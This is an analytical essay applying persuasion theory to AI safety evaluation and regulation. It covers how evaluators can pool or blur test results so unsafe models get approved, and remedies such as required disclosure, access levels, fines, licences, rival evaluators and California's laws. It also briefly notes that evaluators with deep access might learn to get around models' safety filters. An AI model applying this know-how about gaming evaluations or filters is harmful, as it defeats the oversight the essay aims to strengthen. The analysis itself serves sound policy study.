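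For the benchmark evaluator, only full disclosure passes the first step, with a guaranteed approval rate of 60 percent. A safety margin gives less protection. If a pass means a 0.95 probability that the model is safe, the opponent can prove that half of the passing models are safe and leave the other half just below the 0.9 needed for approval, which cuts the approval rate from 63 percent to 32 percent. Full disclosure lowers the approval rate by less than seven points compared with the benchmark rule, so an evaluator that expects other sources to contradict or supplement its report has good reason to choose it.

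Robustness doesn't always require full disclosure, however. In Dworczak and Pavan's main example, half of the defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least two thirds, and gives the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. The standard solution groups half the innocent defendants with all the guilty ones. A hostile witness can reduce its payoff to almost nothing by occasionally identifying a felon, because the probability of guilt in the rest of the group then falls just below the threshold for conviction.

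The robust solution identifies every innocent defendant but doesn't distinguish between the two crimes. If no witness appears, all the guilty defendants get the maximum sentence. If a hostile witness appears, the worst outcome is the same as under full disclosure. An AI evaluator in a similar position would identify every unsafe model but might give good and excellent models the same grade.

Wu and Ye tested the effect of a real opponent by adding a second sender, who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. The second sender saw the first sender's detector and message before choosing its own detector. In theory, the first sender should then reveal everything. First senders did use the blurred detector 18 percentage points less often than lone senders had, but it was still their most common choice. Receivers guessed correctly 93 percent of the time, up from 86 percent, mainly because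 of what the second sender revealed. First senders had little reason to change further, because second senders and receivers made enough mistakes that the blurred detector earned first senders as much as the perfect one.

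## What a regulator should require

So far, "best" has meant best for the evaluator. In the benchmark, with a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator's best report is worth nothing to the regulator. A regulator with enough legal power can instead dictate what the report contains, penalise errors, ask for a second opinion or choose the evaluator.

### Better information is not the same as more grades

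A regulator acting alone never does worse with a more informative report. If it has the exact score, it can work out what a vaguer report would have contained and make the same decision. It does better whenever the exact score leads it to a different decision. This reasoning doesn't always apply when the regulator must also consider how developers will respond. In Lichtig and Mass's model, the regulator chose a less accurate test because that made developers disclose more.

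An evaluator that shares the regulator's goals has a convex payoff curve, so it should disclose everything it safely can. The theory counts only the report's effect on the release decision, but some details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, could leak and do harm whatever the regulator decided.

The example with three equally common scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 shows what the regulator loses when the evaluator's goals differ from its own. Suppose the regulator gets 0 from blocking a model, m − 0.6 from restricting it and 4m − 3.3 from releasing it, where m is the average score implied by the message. The regulator then restricts models once m reaches 0.6 and releases them once it reaches 0.9, as before.

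| Report | Messages | Evaluator's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 3 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| "Top score" or "lower" | 2 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Evaluator's best "release or block" report | 2 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| Evaluator's best three-message report | 3 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Evaluator's best "restrict or block" report | 2 | 0.417 | 0 |

If the evaluator switches from "release or block" to its best three-message report, the regulator loses a fifth of its payoff. Under "release or block", 125 of the 300 models go into the release group, and each is worth 0.3 to the regulator. With three messages, only 100 do. Another 100 get restricted releases, which are worth nothing to the regulator because an average of 0.6 leaves it indifferent between restricting and blocking.

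The three-message report is less informative in some respects, but it identifies all the models that score 0, whereas "release or block" groups them with middling ones. A regulator that gained m − 0.3 from approving a model would get 0.3 from the three-message report and 0.25 from "release or block".

A law that only required three grades could therefore give this regulator a payoff of 0.233 or 0.1, depending on who decided what the grades meant. If the regulator sets the cutoff, two grades give it as much as the exact scores do. But a cutoff suits only one set of payoffs. If restricting a model were worth m − 0.4, the regulator would want to restrict the middling models, and grouping them with the worst would lower its payoff by 0.033 per model.

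These requirements help only if the results can change a decision. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may have limited value if their findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating what embedded evaluators find.

### Asking for the results as well as the verdict

The most direct remedy is to require the underlying results. In the benchmark, a regulator that sees them gains 0.6 per model instead of nothing.

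A rule about disclosure needs to be accompanied by a rule about testing, because an evaluator could disclose every answer and still give the regulator less information by choosing a weaker test. The five-task test described earlier passes about one unsafe model in six, and publishing every answer wouldn't tell the regulator which of the passing models were unsafe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, contains such a rule. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Under the Code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)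 proposes interpreting "appropriate" using three access levels, which are separate from Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Matching standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
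| AL3 | All internal data, and the ability to retrain the model | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

By this standard, the regulator in the theory would need AL3, because its decision depends on the report. Practice was well short of AL3 in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues noted that Apollo Research and AISI had received less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments covered in their paper took over 20 working days.

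Secrecy and security concerns limit how much access to models a regulator can require companies to give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters may learn how to get around those filters, and that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Staff who review several companies could also carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file. Some of the more technical solutions, which would let evaluators run calculations on a model without seeing its secrets, are not yet efficient enough.

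Another option is to let the evaluator see the confidential material and tell the regulator whether it matters. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators. Evaluators would read the company's unredacted risk report, then publish a review covering any disagreement with its main claims and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and material. This is a sensible compromise for the public, but it is second best for a regulator, who would get another verdict instead of the results and would again have to ask what the evaluator wants.

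### Making errors expensive

A regulator could also leave the report alone and change the evaluator's payoff curve. Suppose the evaluator has to state a probability p that the model is safe and later pays a fine of

λ(p − ω)²

where ω is 1 if the model proves safe and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is in units of the evaluator's gain from an approval. If the report leaves the regulator's belief at μ and the evaluator states that figure, the expected fine is λμ(1 − μ). This is zero when the report settles the question and highest when μ is one half, so the fine makes vagueness expensive.

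In the benchmark, the payoff curve above the threshold becomes 1 − λμ(1 − μ). Full disclosure is best if the curve never rises above the straight line between its two ends, whose height is μ. This requires

1 − λμ(1 − μ) ≤ μ, or λ ≥ 1/μ

The condition is strictest at the threshold, so λ must be at least 1/t, or about 1.11 when t is 0.9. The same number came up earlier for public blame that grows with the evaluator's confidence, because the expected loss has the same form.

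A λ of 1.11 is enough for an evaluator that keeps its promises. But an evaluator that breaks them could learn that a model is unsafe, still state a 0.9 probability that it is safe, collect its gain of 1 and pay a fine of 0.81 × 1.11 = 0.9. If the regulator takes stated probabilities at face value, λ has to be at least 1/t², or about 1.23, to remove this profit.

A cautious evaluator, which wants refusals, needs a much larger fine, and the same calculation gives λ ≥ 1/(1 − t), or 10. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of evaluator it has would need the higher figure.

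The main objection is that no one finds out whether a blocked model was safe. This matters less when the evaluator wants approvals, because its false statements concern models that go on sale. But the cautious evaluator's errors all concern blocked models, so it would never be fined. The regulator could have a second team exhaustively test one blocked model in ten and multiply the fine by ten. With λ at 10, the maximum fine would be worth 100 approvals, which a small nonprofit might be unable to pay.

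Faults in released models can also go unnoticed. If only one unsafe model in twenty ever causes visible harm, an evaluator that knows a model is unsafe can honestly forecast a 95 percent chance of no visible harm. A regulator that mistook this for a 95 percent chance of safety would approve the model. Whoever designs such a fine would therefore have to decide what counts as "unsafe" and who checks, which may be harder than choosing λ.

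A stricter pass mark is simpler. If the benchmark regulator could bind itself to approve only at 0.99, the evaluator would pass fewer unsafe models and the regulator would gain 0.55 per model. But a regulator that received a report of 0.95 would rather approve than refuse, so the evaluator may not believe it will hold to 0.99 unless a law fixes the pass mark. A very high pass mark would also block every model if even the best test couldn't reach it.

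### Licences that keep unsafe models away

Developers often know more about their models than a test can show, and a regulator can use this. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences that developers pay for and whose value depends on test results.

In the five-task test, suppose entry costs 1, and the licence is worth 5 to a developer whose model passes and nothing otherwise. A safe model always passes, so its developer makes 4. An unsafe model passes 16.8 percent of the time, so its licence is worth 0.84 on average, which is less than the fee, and its developer stays away. Only safe models enter, even though the test alone would have let through about one unsafe model in six. The scheme depends on developers knowing whether their own models are safe and responding rationally to the odds.

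Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licences can attract every compliant developer and keep out every non-compliant one only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. With a technical condition about boundaries, this is also sufficient. Checklists often allow compliant mixtures of non-compliant models. Suppose the rules allow harmful answers to at most 10 percent of questions about hacking and 10 percent of questions about biology. One model gives harmful answers 16 percent of the time on hacking and 2 percent on biology, and another does the reverse. Each model breaks one limit, but a service that sends half its users to each has a rate of 9 percent on both topics and meets the standard. If the regulator tightens the standard to exclude this service, it also turns away a developer whose single model has a rate of 9 percent on both.

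### A second evaluator

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in a theoretical paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion* like Wu and Ye's experiment, ask whether several senders reveal more information than a single sender. The answer depends on what the senders want and what each can reveal.

When every evaluator can add any information it likes, a set of reports is stable if no evaluator would want to reveal more at any belief the reports produce. On the graph, each evaluator's payoff curve has to touch its own string at every one of those beliefs. In the benchmark, the curve of an evaluator that wants approvals touches its string at 0 and from 0.9 upwards. A second evaluator that also wants approvals has the same curve, so the one-in-six rule can remain stable and the regulator may learn no more from both evaluators than from one.

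The cautious evaluator's curve touches its string at every belief below 0.9 and at 1. The only beliefs at which both curves touch their strings are 0 and 1, so using one evaluator of each kind leads to full disclosure, and the regulator gains 0.6 per model. Neither evaluator has to value honesty or share the regulator's goals.

Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition between senders can increase or reduce the information revealed. They identify a condition under which competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences: each sender must be able to bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative, no matter what the others do. An evaluator with shallow access can't meet this condition.

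Instead of adding a rival with full access, the regulator could add a compulsory second test that catches half of the unsafe models passing the first. If the first evaluator doesn't expect the second test, it catches three of the benchmark's six false passes, and the regulator gains 0.3 per model. If the first evaluator knows about the second test, it passes 12 unsafe models instead of six. The second test catches six of them, the other six are approved, and the regulator again gains nothing.

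More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking developers to admit several evaluation organisations that cover a range of risks and to let them report their disagreements. The broad coverage is good, but a team that studies hacking and one that studies biology don't compete in Gentzkow and Kamenica's sense. To compete, at least two organisations would have to examine the same risk with similar access, which costs more and exposes secrets to more people.

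It's also hard to find an evaluator that reliably wants refusals. A regulator could create that incentive by paying evaluators for each serious flaw they find, but the letter rejects any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. A sceptical organisation that cares about the outcome for its own reasons might fill the role, if a developer would give it access.

### Who hires and who pays

Unlike verifiers that report on the same model, verifiers that compete for customers can lose business by disclosing everything, even if they have no interest of their own in approvals. Suppose one licensed firm discloses everything and another follows the one-in-six rule. A developer that doesn't yet know whether its model is safe expects a 60 percent chance of approval with the first firm and 67 percent with the second, so it hires the second.

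This is the main worry in the AI Frontiers essay against letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. The essay also sets out the case for private verification, which is that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their standards current. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies don't have the final say on their own safety or accounts. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest AI developers to retain licensed verifiers.

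Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours having CAISI decide, with other government bodies and outside experts, how much risk is acceptable. This would give the government control of what the theory calls the threshold. A verifier could then not openly lower the threshold, but it could still choose its tests so that each pass only just clears it.

Both the open letter and California's new law SB 813 forbid pay that depends on results. In the benchmark, this ban would have no effect by itself as long as the evaluator still hoped for repeat business, because the size of the gain from approval doesn't matter. But it would let the regulator set smaller fines. If an approval is worth $1 million to an evaluator, λ = 1.11 means a maximum fine of $1.11 million. If the ban cuts that value to $100,000, a maximum fine of $111,000 is enough.

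The alternative in the AI Frontiers essay is compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgements of risk. An insurer loses a fixed amount when an unsafe release leads to a claim, and the earlier liability calculation showed that such a loss produces full disclosure once it outweighs the gain. Insurers can also pay much larger sums than most evaluators. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so its incentives weaken for the disasters that worry regulators most.

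CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't price AI risk because they can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, but an insurer of a few large developers could demand far more access. It would then need its own evaluators, though it would at least want them to find faults.

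The regulator could instead assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. That would end the commercial relationship between evaluators and developers, but officials who fear blame might favour evaluators that raise too many alarms. Developers would also keep some leverage unless evaluators had a legal right to access their systems. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on companies' permission to use their systems, and that is true of unpaid evaluators too.

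### California's "trust but verify"

California has so far relied mainly on disclosure. Its law SB 53, passed in 2025, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence is meant to inform later policy, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

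SB 53 requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

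That prohibition deals with forgery better than with pooling. If a model scores 0.3, a company that reports a score "above 0.25" is telling the truth. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the published assessments as summaries, which leave the company considerable choice about which differences to mention. A court might still find some vague summaries misleading.

The "verify" half is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking a robust requirement for third-party verification, and quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, provides for state-designated verifiers but does not require companies to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the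 state until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Legislators also removed a provision that could have distorted the verifiers' reports. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have made certification itself valuable, adding a jump to the developer's payoff like the one behind the one-in-six rule. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

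Illinois has gone further and requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under an audit mandate, an auditor must produce a report, but the regulator still has to decide what the auditor tests, how much of the evidence it sees and who chooses the auditor.

Singer and colleagues think California will need a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents. They say the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how incident reports should be handled. More detailed frameworks would leave companies less room to pool good and bad results. Incident reports would provide some of the outcome data needed to fine inaccurate forecasts, at least for models already in use.
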